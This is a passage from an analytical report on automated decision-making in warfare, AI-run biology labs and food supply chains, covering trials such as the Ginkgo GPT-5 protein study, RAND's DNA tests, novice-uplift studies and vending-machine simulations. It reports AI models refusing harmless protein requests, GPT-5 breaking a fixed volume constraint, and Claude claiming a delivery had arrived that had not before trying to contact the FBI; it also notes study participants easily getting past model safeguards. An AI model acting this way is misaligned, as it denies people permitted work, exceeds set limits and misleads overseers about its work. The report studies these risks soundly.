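On these figures, firing would be the right choice even if the computer were wrong nine times out of ten. But the calculation includes only two options, firing and doing nothing. A crew with twenty seconds to check a flight plan or load a missing code may avoid both kinds of death. The case for automating the launch is therefore strong when there is no time to check, but weak on a quiet night when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

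### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Offensive weapons have far fewer recorded uses. Many articles trace the first autonomous attack on people to Libya in 2020. Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* mentions a report by UN experts suggesting that a Turkish-made drone hunted down fighters loyal to General Khalifa Haftar.

A March 2021 report by the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya described drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" pursuing Khalifa Haftar's retreating forces. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to an operator.

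The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do, but gave no evidence that a particular one had chosen its own target, and did not identify anyone whom one had killed. The passage also covers ordinary armed drones, so some or all of the attacks may have been under remote control. Sharkey had written in early 2020 that Turkey planned to send "autonomous" Kargu drones to Syria, but STM's chief executive said after the panel's report that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had a commercial reason to say so, though sellers also have a reason to exaggerate autonomy.

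Investigators can identify a drone's model from its wreckage, but the wreckage may not show whether a person or the drone chose the target. To find out, they would need the drone's internal records or the operator's account. Without either, it is plausible that a weapon with an autonomous mode was present in a combat zone in Libya, but there is no proof that it killed anyone autonomously.

### Drones that finish the attack in Ukraine

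According to Mother Jones, many drones in the Ukraine war have AI that takes over only for the final 500 metres of the flight. An operator picks the target on a video screen, and software then keeps the drone pointed at it. Jamming is strongest near the target, where a drone under remote control would often lose its signal and miss.

A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. The operator can still call off the attack in that time if the radio link works. The American crew over Kosovo could turn their missile away in its last seconds only because they still controlled it. If the drone's link fails, nobody can stop the attack when a civilian walks up to the vehicle or the software locks onto the wrong object.

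This hands over much less control than letting a drone search for its own targets. It may also reduce stray hits, since a drone that loses contact with its pilot can come down on something other than its target. But Computer Weekly reports that Ukrainian companies have also developed drones that coordinate in swarms, and these make it harder to tell which attack a person has approved.

### Target software in Gaza and Iran

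In Gaza, the disputed software chose whom to attack but did not fire weapons. Mother Jones reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. The army did not necessarily attack every detected target, so the number indicates how much the software was used but not what effects it had.

The most serious allegations come from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, a program that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew the software was wrong in about 10% of cases.

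The army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers are right, the army formally kept a human in the loop, but that person did very little. Someone working at that pace could approve 180 targets an hour, about 18 of them wrongly marked. Checking that each target was male would catch almost none of these errors, because most people wrongly marked would also be men. If the army is right, the software supported analysts' decisions, and their own examination of each target was the important safeguard. Records of how long each review took and how often analysts rejected a name would settle much of this disagreement.

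The clearest confirmation that American forces have used AI to find targets predates the war with Iran. Maven, a Pentagon programme, uses AI to pick out possible targets in drone and satellite images. In February 2024, a Central Command official told Bloomberg that it had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The official also said that people checked what Maven found, but this doesn't show how good the checks were.

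Mother Jones reports that the Pentagon has been using AI-powered weapons and tools such as Claude in the 2026 war. The Pentagon and Anthropic, Claude's developer, have disagreed over its military uses. Officials could use a language model to summarise intelligence, translate messages, plan supplies or rank targets for attack, and these uses carry very different risks. Claude's use in the war therefore does not establish that it selected targets. To blame Claude for a particular strike, an investigator would need to know what it recommended, what else the officers saw and whether they would have made the same decision without it.

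### Whether machines reduce civilian harm

Supporters of automated targeting argue that it reduces civilian deaths by making attacks more accurate. Critics quoted by Computer Weekly think the war in Gaza disproves this. Israeli forces had killed more than 42,000 people there by late September 2024, according to local health authorities. A toll that high is evidence against any claim that AI guarantees restraint. But it cannot show whether the software made attacks more or less accurate, because the number also depends on what the army chose to bomb, which weapons it used, and how many civilian deaths its commanders would accept.

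Software can improve accuracy and still increase the total harm. Suppose an army makes 100 attacks a week and 20 of them hit the wrong target. If automation halves the error rate but lets the army make 500 attacks a week, 50 will hit the wrong target. Finding targets faster is one of the main reasons armies want the technology, so a lower error rate alone would not show that it reduces harm.

Mother Jones cites a UN report that attributes more than 80% of 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026 to drone strikes. That total includes strikes by both semi-autonomous drones and drones that people flew by remote control. It is evidence of the harm drones do, but it doesn't show whether more autonomy increases or reduces that harm.

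A fair test would compare attacks made with and without the software on similar targets in similar surroundings. It would count civilian casualties, attacks that people cancelled and legitimate targets that escaped. Independent investigators would have to check the results on the ground, because an army that misidentifies someone may also record the victim as an enemy. Armies hold most of the necessary records and have little incentive to publish the damaging ones.

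### Error rates from Patriot

Patriot's record in Iraq is unusual because both the number of engagements and the mistakes are public. Hawley's 2007 report counts 11 engagements by American units. Nine destroyed enemy missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. The rate is very uncertain because there were so few cases. A standard 95% confidence interval, assuming each engagement carried the same independent risk, runs from about 2% to 52%.

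The loss rate also depends on what one counts. Two losses in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,500, which looks very safe. The table compares the real war with an imaginary one in which the enemy fires 200 missiles and everything else stays the same.

| | Iraq, 2003 | Imaginary heavier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles engaged | 9 | 200 |
| Flights by friendly aircraft | 41,000 | 41,000 |
| Friendly aircraft shot down | 2 | 2 |
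| Losses per friendly flight | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Share of engagements that hit a friendly aircraft | 18% | 1% |

The system is equally likely to mistake an aircraft for a missile in both columns. A far larger share of its engagements are mistakes in the first column because there were so few real missiles to shoot at. A test against a mass attack could therefore produce a 1% error rate, and that figure would badly mislead crews who trusted it in a war with few missiles and many friendly flights.

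Nobody has published comparable totals for the Kargu-2, the drones in Ukraine or the targeting software in Gaza. Investigators also tend to choose cases that ended badly, and they rarely write up a crew that rightly ignored an alarm or an automatic launch that saved a base. The detailed inquiries into Patriot concern allied airmen, whose own services knew they were missing and wanted to know why. A civilian whom software mistakes for a combatant may never be recorded as an error, so a low count of known mistakes on the ground is weak evidence that few occurred.

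## Trials of AI in biological laboratories

Laboratories began letting AI models choose experiments only a few years ago, so biology has no accident record like that of the Patriot missile system. The evidence comes from trials, many of them run by companies that sell the technology. These trials cover fairly harmless work, and the main difficulty is judging how far their results apply to dangerous work.

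### Self-driving and cloud laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out in a closed loop. A cloud laboratory can supply the robots, and its orders may come from an AI model instead of a scientist.

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of autonomy for AI systems in science. A "tool" carries out defined tasks under direct supervision, an "analyst" works within limits that people set, and a "scientist" forms its own hypotheses and proposes new lines of research. The paper found no verified case of a system making a new discovery and confirming it by experiment from start to finish. In the projects that came closest, people still ran the physical experiments, critics disputed the novelty of the results, or the whole process took place on a computer. One well-known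 materials project published a correction conceding that its "novel" compounds were new to its prediction software but not to science.

### GPT-5 and a protein recipe

In February 2026, OpenAI and the Boston biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published a detailed account of a loop in operation. GPT-5 had to find a recipe for making a test protein as cheaply as possible using cell-free protein synthesis. In this method, scientists take the protein-building machinery out of cells and mix it with DNA, salts, sugars and other ingredients. The ingredients affect each other, so a good recipe is hard to guess. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can estimate the yield from its brightness.

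Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe each round as follows:

1. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate held 78 different mixtures, four copies of each, plus samples for comparison.
2. A program checked that the ingredients were available, the amounts were allowed and the robots could carry out the design. Some designs failed, so the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many as it needed.
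3. Ginkgo's robots filled the wells, usually kept them warm for 20 hours, and measured the glow.
4. The results went back to GPT-5, which wrote a notebook entry interpreting them and designed the next plates.

The team completed six rounds in six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a total of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, although Smith and colleagues count only 480 of those plates in the six rounds. The cheapest recipe cut the cost per gram by 40% and raised the yield by 27%.

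| | Best earlier recipe | Cheapest GPT-5 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per gram of protein | $698 | $422 |
| Yield in small tubes, grams per litre | 2.39 | 3.04 |
| Yield in 384-well plates, grams per litre | about 0.25 | 0.29 |

The percentages come from the small tubes, which people filled by hand and where the mixture gets more oxygen. In the robots' plates, this recipe did only slightly better than the old one, though another GPT-5 recipe nearly tripled the old recipe's yield there. The team also took the old recipe's figures from the publication that introduced it instead of running the two recipes side by side, so differences between laboratories may account for some of the gain.

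### What people still did

Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' procedures, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and removed the finished plates. When copies of the same mixture gave very different results in the first round, the staff adjusted the stock solutions so the robots could measure them more accurately. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 extra ingredients, and staff bought those they could find for sale.

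After the third round, staff improved the DNA and the cell extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the best earlier recipe. Performance then jumped. Because staff made all these changes at once, the trial can't show how much of the jump was due to GPT-5's reasoning.

The team also had a second language model, told to act as a senior scientist, grade the designs. Some of the best recipes came from designs with low grades, and costs kept falling in two rounds without grading. The grading therefore showed no clear benefit, although the trial wasn't set up to test this properly.

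In the Ginkgo trial, nobody had to approve each plate, so people were at most on the loop for individual mixtures. They were in the loop for new ingredients, because someone had to buy them. In an earlier OpenAI trial, GPT-5 proposed only 8 to 10 reactions at a time, so the human scientists who carried them out could think about each one. The last round of the Ginkgo trial contained 7,809 mixtures, which would have taken 130 hours to review at one minute each.

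Two of the 480 plates had serious flaws that the checking program missed. On one, GPT-5 had changed a volume that was supposed to stay fixed, to make room for other ingredients, and the wells were too full. On the other, a mistake in converting units left only two sugars in each well. The error rate is low, but it includes only the flaws that people noticed afterwards. An error that only lowered the yield could have looked like a poor recipe.

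### Why this is far from work with live viruses

The flawed plates wasted some of the laboratory's materials and time. A cell-free mixture isn't alive, so it can't multiply or infect anyone. Success is also easy to measure, and the robots can test thousands of mixtures cheaply in parallel. Viruses, by contrast, grow only inside living cells, which need days of care and can become contaminated. A mistake with a dangerous virus may infect the person who made it.

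GPT-5 could choose only from ingredients and amounts that Ginkgo had entered in advance, and it couldn't change what the robots did with them. Its results didn't fully carry over even to other harmless proteins. When the team tried one of the recipes on twelve such proteins, only six were produced in clearly visible amounts.

The trial is good evidence that a language model can improve a recipe when success is measured by a single number and people have already built a reliable test, but weak evidence about projects where most of the difficulty is getting the experiment to work at all. OpenAI notes that people had to improve the procedures and handle the ingredients, but also that the results may matter for biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate or accidental biological harm.

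### Designing DNA and using biological software

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tested whether agents based on eight AI models could do some of the steps in turning a biological idea into physical material. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026) summarises the test. Each agent used a simulated benchtop machine that makes short pieces of DNA, and had to design pieces that would fit together into a longer one. The target was DNA for either a harmless glowing protein or one part of an influenza virus.

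Models released before GPT-5 kept making a small mistake that would have ruined the result, but GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably avoided it. RAND also had a laboratory make one agent's design for the harmless protein, and the bacteria that received it glowed green. The agent's laboratory instructions needed only minor changes.

Four of the eight models refused every request about influenza. Two of those four also refused roughly half the requests about the harmless protein, which would frustrate a legitimate scientist. RAND did not seriously try to get around the refusals and warned against treating them as effective protection.

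*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), RAND's other test, examined whether agents could use specialised biology software, which normally takes expertise. Many of the seven models scored around 80% when asked which program performs a given function, but all of them did worse when they had to work out the right program from a realistic research scenario. They could operate the two programs in the test, but most couldn't do so consistently, and many failures came from mishandled data. Adding biological detail to the instructions didn't reliably help, so even an expert might find it hard to predict what an agent needs to be told.

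Lee and colleagues conclude that agents may make such software easier for non-experts to use. But the tests covered only the first stages of using it, and nobody made anything from the results. Writing instructions for laboratory robots may be less of an obstacle than the Ginkgo trial suggests. In *ABC-Bench*, a set of tests that includes this task, agents outperformed the median human expert. Ginkgo's staff chose to write the robots' procedures themselves to keep GPT-5 focused on the recipe.

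### Viruses that infect bacteria

RAND's tests involved single genes and proteins. In September 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported making working viruses from entire genomes designed by an AI model. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and not people. The model had been trained on genomes instead of text. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its original training data to make misuse harder.

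The scientists tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working phages. Only laboratory work could show which ones would. The result shows that AI design is no longer limited to single proteins. However, the natural phage used as a template is one of the smallest and best-studied viruses known, so the result doesn't show that a model could design a virus that infects people. AI assisted with the design, but scientists chose the goal, built the phages and ran the tests.

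### Benefits for vaccines and drugs

Phages could help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Bacteria also evolve resistance to phages, so doctors would benefit from being able to order new ones quickly.

Researchers already use cell-free synthesis to make trial versions of antibodies, and a manufacturer has used it to produce an antibody-based drug. Cheaper mixtures let researchers test more candidates on the same budget. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also describe a group of AI agents that designed small antibody-like proteins against SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Scientists made the proteins and confirmed that they bound to variants of the virus. Other systems have proposed new uses for existing drugs and a treatment for an eye disease, and laboratory tests supported these proposals.

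Such results are early steps, because a protein that binds to a virus in a dish may still fail as a medicine. An AI model can't remove the need for safety tests and trials in patients, which often take years. Even in the laboratory, the speed of the robots may not determine how long the work takes. One Ginkgo test took about a day, but six rounds took six months, during which staff also had to find ingredients and fix practical problems.

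Speed would matter most in an outbreak, when finding a good vaccine candidate a few weeks sooner could save many lives. A blanket ban on AI in laboratories would give up that benefit and also stop AI from doing much routine work that poses little danger.

### Accidents and contamination

Dangerous microbes have escaped from laboratories in accidents that did not involve AI. In 2004, two researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, a severe respiratory disease, although neither had knowingly handled live virus. Investigators suspected that the source was a batch of virus that staff had not fully inactivated. The disease spread to others, including a nurse and the mother of one of the researchers. Nine people fell ill in all, and the mother died.

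In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out near Pirbright in southern England. A research institute and a vaccine manufacturer shared a site there, and both worked with the virus. Britain's Health and Safety Executive concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old drains into the soil and left the site on vehicle wheels. The outbreak reached eight farms.

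Both accidents happened because people relied on a safeguard that had failed without their noticing, not because the experiment was badly chosen. A self-driving laboratory could have the same weakness. Robots would reduce some risks, because fewer people would stand near open samples. But staff would still have to repair the machines and remove the waste, and with fewer people in the room, there might be nobody to notice a cracked tube or a puddle on the floor.

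These cases show what kind of harm is possible but not how often it happens. Laboratories don't report every infection, and nobody knows how many experiments finish without one. It isn't yet possible to say whether an AI-run laboratory would have more accidents than an ordinary one.

In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise danger in laboratories. They used a robot's cameras to photograph workbenches, sinks and fume hoods (ventilated cabinets for handling hazardous substances), and built 164 tasks from these scenes. A model had to identify the hazards, explain them and plan a safe response, which for the worst hazards meant refusing the task. People with relevant training took the same test.

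| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Trained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | 76% | 77% | 92% |
| Overall safety score, out of 100 | 53.7 | 52.6 | 87.3 |
| Serious hazards underestimated | 33% | 23% | 5.5% |

GPT-5.2 scored highest on safety among the models listed, and Gemini 3 Pro was the least likely to underestimate a serious hazard. Both did much better on multiple-choice questions than when they had to find the danger themselves, so a model that passes a written safety test may still be unsafe in a laboratory. Models tended to overlook transparent glassware, and they did much worse when the researchers removed explicit safety rules from the instructions.

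The safety score averages several measures, and another language model graded some of the answers, so the size of the gap is approximate. The safety rules behind the test mainly concern chemicals. Biological hazards may be harder to recognise, because a camera can show a warning label on a bottle but not a virus on a glove.

### A permitted goal that leads to dangerous research

There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself or made a dangerous pathogen in unsupervised experiments, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. The article also argues that an agent can be unsafe even if nobody has asked it to do harm, because it may reach a dangerous step while pursuing a legitimate goal.

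Vaccine researchers want to know how a virus might change to escape the immune system so that they can prepare for future strains. One of the programs in Lee and colleagues' test predicts such changes. Someone who wanted to cause harm might also be interested in these predictions. An agent trying to make them more accurate might propose checking them against real viruses. Checking predictions by experiment is good practice in most of science, but here it could mean creating a virus more dangerous than any in nature.

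The overfull plate in the Ginkgo trial is a minor example of the same pattern. GPT-5 was asked to produce protein cheaply within a fixed volume, and it submitted a design that exceeded that volume. The team found the problem only after the robots had run the plate, and then updated the checking program. Correcting the program afterwards is reasonable for a harmless mixture, but for a dangerous pathogen the program would have to catch the problem before the robots ran the design.

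A scientist who reviews an agent's proposals could miss the danger, because each step may look like a sensible continuation of the last. A laboratory could reduce this risk by deciding before the project starts which kinds of experiment are off limits, and having a machine enforce those limits. But the limits would only cover dangers that someone had foreseen, and limits that are too broad would block the research that vaccines depend on.

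The risk that an AI agent with a legitimate biological goal will drift into dangerous work is mostly inferred from how optimisation works and from the nature of dual-use research. No published trial has tested this in a real laboratory, and such a trial would be hard to run safely. A simulated laboratory could at least show how often agents propose dangerous steps.

### Misuse by a customer

If a customer intends harm, the laboratory or the AI developer would have to notice this. The instructions sent to a cloud laboratory may not reveal an experiment's purpose, so the laboratory also needs to know who its customers are. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues warn that existing policy doesn't address the combination of capable models and laboratories that anyone can use remotely.

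How much AI would help such a customer depends partly on whether it can replace training. Written tests suggest AI could help a lot. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Beginners also benefit when the work stays on a computer. Scale AI, which helped run one such study, describes ten tasks on subjects including virology and DNA design, some lasting up to 13 hours. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), participants with language models outperformed those without. But on many of the tests they did worse than the models did alone, much as in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. The vast majority reported no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

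Physical laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The researchers switched off the models' extra safety filters and gave participants no training beyond laboratory safety and the use of AI.

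Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show that AI made people less likely to finish. AI seemed to help with parts of the work. About 69% of people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner on average. They also got further through almost every stage of the tasks.

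The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. People with access to AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a beginner what to do with their hands.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The results are compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or with no benefit. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

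The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which newer ones have overtaken. Active Site, the organisation that ran it, recommends repeating such studies regularly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement. This estimate is a judgement, but it illustrates why a result from one generation of models can't establish the risk from later ones.

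Later evidence is limited. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten beginners planned how to reconstruct a virus using the company's own model and ten others used a competitor's. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped beginners. But every participant had an AI model, so the trial can't show how well they would have done without one. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory either, and Reflection acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant. The company has begun trials that include laboratory work.

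Hong and colleagues' result is less reassuring when cloud laboratories are available. Their beginners had to do everything by hand, and practical skill was one of the main obstacles. A customer who orders an experiment from a robotic laboratory doesn't need that skill. For now, the customer still needs the laboratory's staff, who prepared the materials and solved the practical problems in the Ginkgo trial. Those employees can notice a suspicious order, and a laboratory that automates their work will lose that check unless it adds another.

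## Automated decisions in the food supply

Food companies are also losing people who might notice a strange order or a warm freezer. An opinion article on SciTechDaily argues that businesses treat manual procedures as a cost, gradually abandon them and stop training staff to override the software. How much this matters depends on how well the software makes decisions and how often it stops working. Simulations and one small shop run by an AI give some evidence about the quality of its decisions, and a series of cyberattacks shows what happens when it stops working.

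### From field to shop

On some farms, sensors measure soil moisture, and a program opens the irrigation valves when the soil gets too dry. This closed loop can run for weeks without anyone approving a step. Other software recommends how much fertiliser to use but leaves the farmer to apply it. An autonomous sprayer applies chemicals itself. Tractors with satellite guidance can steer themselves while a driver watches from the cab. Someone watching a driverless tractor from the farmhouse is on the loop only if they can stop it in time.

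After the harvest, most decisions are about quantities and permissions. Forecasting software estimates what customers will buy, and ordering software uses the estimate to place orders. Controllers in warehouses, lorries and shops keep food cold, start defrost cycles and log temperatures. Before a lorry leaves, another program may check the shipment's records and issue a release code.

Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, such as freezers and pumps. Food and Ag-ISAC is an American group through which food companies share information about cyberattacks. Its report *State of the Threat* (2026) lists robotic harvesters, automated feed mills and cold stores that adjust themselves, and warns that companies are connecting such equipment faster than their security staff can keep track of it.

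People have much more time to correct some mistakes than others. A farmer can often water a dry field a day late, but can't remove a herbicide after spraying it. A buyer can cancel a wrong order until the supplier ships it. A freezer that starts heating can ruin its contents overnight, when nobody is in the shop.

According to SciTechDaily, early-warning systems and precision agriculture, which uses data to decide when to plant or water, have reduced losses and improved yields. These gains are hard to express as a single number. Better technology has been the main source of higher farm productivity for more than a century, and hundreds of millions of people still don't get enough to eat. A company that refused all automation would keep losing food it could have saved.

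### Data, goals and scale

AI in farming poses three types of risk, which come from its data, overly narrow goals, and the use of one system on a very large scale.

For decades, agricultural researchers concentrated on wheat, rice and maize, and they collected far less data about cassava, sorghum and quinoa, which matter more to many of the poorest farmers. Datasets also contain little about methods such as growing crops among trees. Research institutes store data in incompatible formats, so developers can't easily combine what exists. A model trained on data from large single-crop fields may give bad advice to a farmer who grows several crops together, and a farmer who loses a harvest because of bad advice may ignore good advice later.

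A system designed only to maximise yield can recommend more fertiliser or pesticide than the soil and water can bear. The damage may appear years later or on a neighbour's land, so it doesn't count against the recommendation. Like the stock-ordering rule discussed earlier, the system would succeed by the measure it was given. Earlier farm technology caused pollution and new pest problems in the same way, without AI.

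The benefits may also go mainly to large farms. About 475 million of the world's 570 million farms are small, and many of their owners lack the money or the internet connection to use such systems. Those who adopt them may come to depend on software they don't understand and can't replace.

A single fault is more serious when many farms depend on the same model or supplier. If farms across a region grow the same variety of a crop and use the same model to manage it, an error in the model could over-fertilise all their fields in the same season. In 2021, ransomware, which locks a company's files until the company pays, hit NEW Cooperative, an American supplier that provided feed grain for 11 million animals.

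Unlike the attack on NEW Cooperative, which happened, a regional crop failure caused by a shared model is a prediction. The prediction rests on the same reasoning as for the common-cause failures described earlier. The likelihood of such a failure depends on how many farms use the same model without checking its advice.

### How small changes become large orders

A small change in demand can grow into a large one as orders pass from shops to suppliers, even when no one makes a mistake. Economists call this the bullwhip effect.

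Suppose a shop's customers normally buy 100 cartons of milk a week. Deliveries take two weeks, and the shop forecasts demand by averaging the last five weeks of sales. It aims to have two weeks of forecast demand in stock or on order. Then one week customers buy 110.

1. The extra 10 cartons raise the five-week average by 2.
2. To cover two weeks at the higher forecast, the shop raises its target stock by 4.
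3. It orders 110 cartons to replace what it sold and another 4 to reach the new target, which makes 114.
4. Five weeks later, the busy week drops out of the average. The forecast falls by 2 and the target by 4, so the shop orders only 96.

Customers bought 10 extra cartons once, but the supplier received one order 14 cartons above normal and a later one 4 below. Every change in demand reaches the supplier twice, first multiplied by 1.4 and then by −0.4. If demand varies randomly and independently from week to week, the variance of the orders, which measures how widely they spread around their average, is therefore 1.4² + 0.4² = 2.12 times the variance of demand.

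For a lead time of L weeks and a forecast averaged over p weeks, the general rule is

variance of orders ≥ (1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²) × variance of demand.

The result is a minimum because many shops also increase their safety stock when sales become erratic, which makes their orders swing more.

The shop's supplier, and that supplier's own supplier, may forecast in the same way from the orders they receive, without seeing the shop's sales. After these three stages, the variance of orders is then at least 2.12³, or about 9.5, times that of demand. If the shop's sales typically vary by 10 cartons a week, the orders that reach the factory vary by about 31.

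Sharing data reduces the swings but doesn't remove them. If all three companies base their forecasts on what customers actually buy, the rule applies to the whole chain, with a lead time of six weeks, and the minimum is 6.28 instead of 9.5. Averaging over ten weeks instead of five helps more, lowering the minimum to 1.48 for one stage and about 3.2 for three. But a ten-week average is slower to pick up a lasting change in demand.

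A forecast that responds strongly to the latest sales is in effect an average over fewer weeks, so orders based on it can swing more. Software bought to react faster can therefore serve a shop well while causing problems for every supplier behind it. Makers of tinned food can store the surplus when orders fall, but a dairy may have to throw milk away one week and turn down orders a few weeks later.

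### Language models in the beer game

Since the 1960s, business schools have taught this effect with the beer game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much beer to order from the next company in the chain. They pay for the stock they hold and for orders they can't yet fill. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks.

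Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to copies of a language model and compared the results with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Without special help, GPT-5 mini ran the chain at 33% lower cost than the students, and Qwen-3 4B, a much smaller model, at 77% lower cost. With better instructions, shared data and limits on spending, the best set-up ran it at 80% lower cost. Models from an earlier generation had run it at roughly twice the students' cost.

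The comparison favours the models somewhat, because 80% was the best result from many set-ups. Students are also not professional supply managers, though Long and colleagues cite research in which the two groups played about equally well. The larger problem is that the same model got very different results when it replayed an identical game. The table covers 30 games of 25 weeks for each set-up, with costs in the game's own units. Variation is the standard deviation as a share of the average.

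| | Average cost | Highest cost | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

With Qwen, the retailer's orders barely differed from one game to the next, but the factory's differed a lot, and the differences grew as the weeks passed. This happened even when customers bought exactly four units every week. The models created these swings, unlike those in the milk example, which start with customers.

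Asking the model the same question 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help. Long and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from poor ordering habits, such as overreacting to a backlog or overlooking stock already on its way, and that repeating the question only reproduces them. Capping what each company could spend stopped panic buying and cut total costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick.

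When every company in the supply chain could see current customer demand, costs fell by 7% to 25% for these three models. But when the models also received five weeks of sales history and an analysis of it, the more advanced ones did worse than with current demand alone.

Training Qwen on the game itself, using pooled experience from all four companies, produced the biggest improvement. When each company's model learned only from its own costs, its orders became slightly steadier, but the extreme orders remained. Real shops, wholesalers and factories are usually separate businesses that keep their costs private, so they may find it hard to repeat the better result.

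### Running vending machines

In other experiments, a single model runs a whole business. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine to stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218 over five runs. One person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. But at least one of Claude's runs ended with no sales. In its shortest run, it acted as if a delivery had arrived when it had not, failed to restock the machine and declared the business closed. It tried to contact the FBI when the simulation kept charging a $2 daily fee.

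These models are now old. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on a harder task. Each model ran 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan and choosing from 1,372 products. All the machines shared one warehouse, where deliveries took three days and stock expired after 30 or 90 days. Restocking a machine required a paid visit. Shi and colleagues modelled customers' choices on sales records from real machines.

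They also had a conventional program, with no language model, run the same business. It estimated demand from the previous 30 days and balanced lost sales against the cost of storage and waste. The table shows the average of three runs for each model and the result of one run of the program.

| | Final assets, thousand yuan | Stock wasted | Shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.60% | 89% |
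| Conventional program | 211 | 0.17% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 0.27% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 1.85% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.16% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 0.60% | 42% |

All five models made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the conventional program, in all three runs. A food company choosing an AI agent should therefore compare the agent with good stock-control software as well as with the company's current staff.

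A company that judged the models only on waste would choose the one whose machines were empty most often. Claude Sonnet 5.5 threw away the least stock, but its machines were empty a quarter of the time. DeepSeek wasted the most, and its machines were empty less than 2% of the time. The conventional program wasted about as little as Claude and kept twice as much shelf space filled.

Checking the warehouse stock would have revealed some of the errors. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product when 2,158 were already in stock and none had sold in the previous month. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more units than it had, corrected the mistake, and then repeated it five days later. In most runs, the models earned less per day near the end than near the beginning, so they did not clearly learn from experience, though conditions in the simulation also changed.

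Three runs in one simulated world are not enough to rank the models reliably. Shi and colleagues also had to make assumptions about how customers respond to prices and weather. The only part of the simulation that concerned food safety was a fine for selling expired products.

### An AI shopkeeper with real customers

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude ran a small shop in the company's office, selling snacks, drinks and other goods to employees. It lost money in the first phase, when it offered generous discounts, gave items away and let customers talk it into selling metal cubes at a loss. Anthropic bore the losses, and nobody went without food.

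In the second phase, the shop used newer models and better tools, and weeks with losses became rare. One of the most useful changes was a simple requirement that the model look up the details before quoting a price or delivery date. Prices and waiting times increased but became more realistic.

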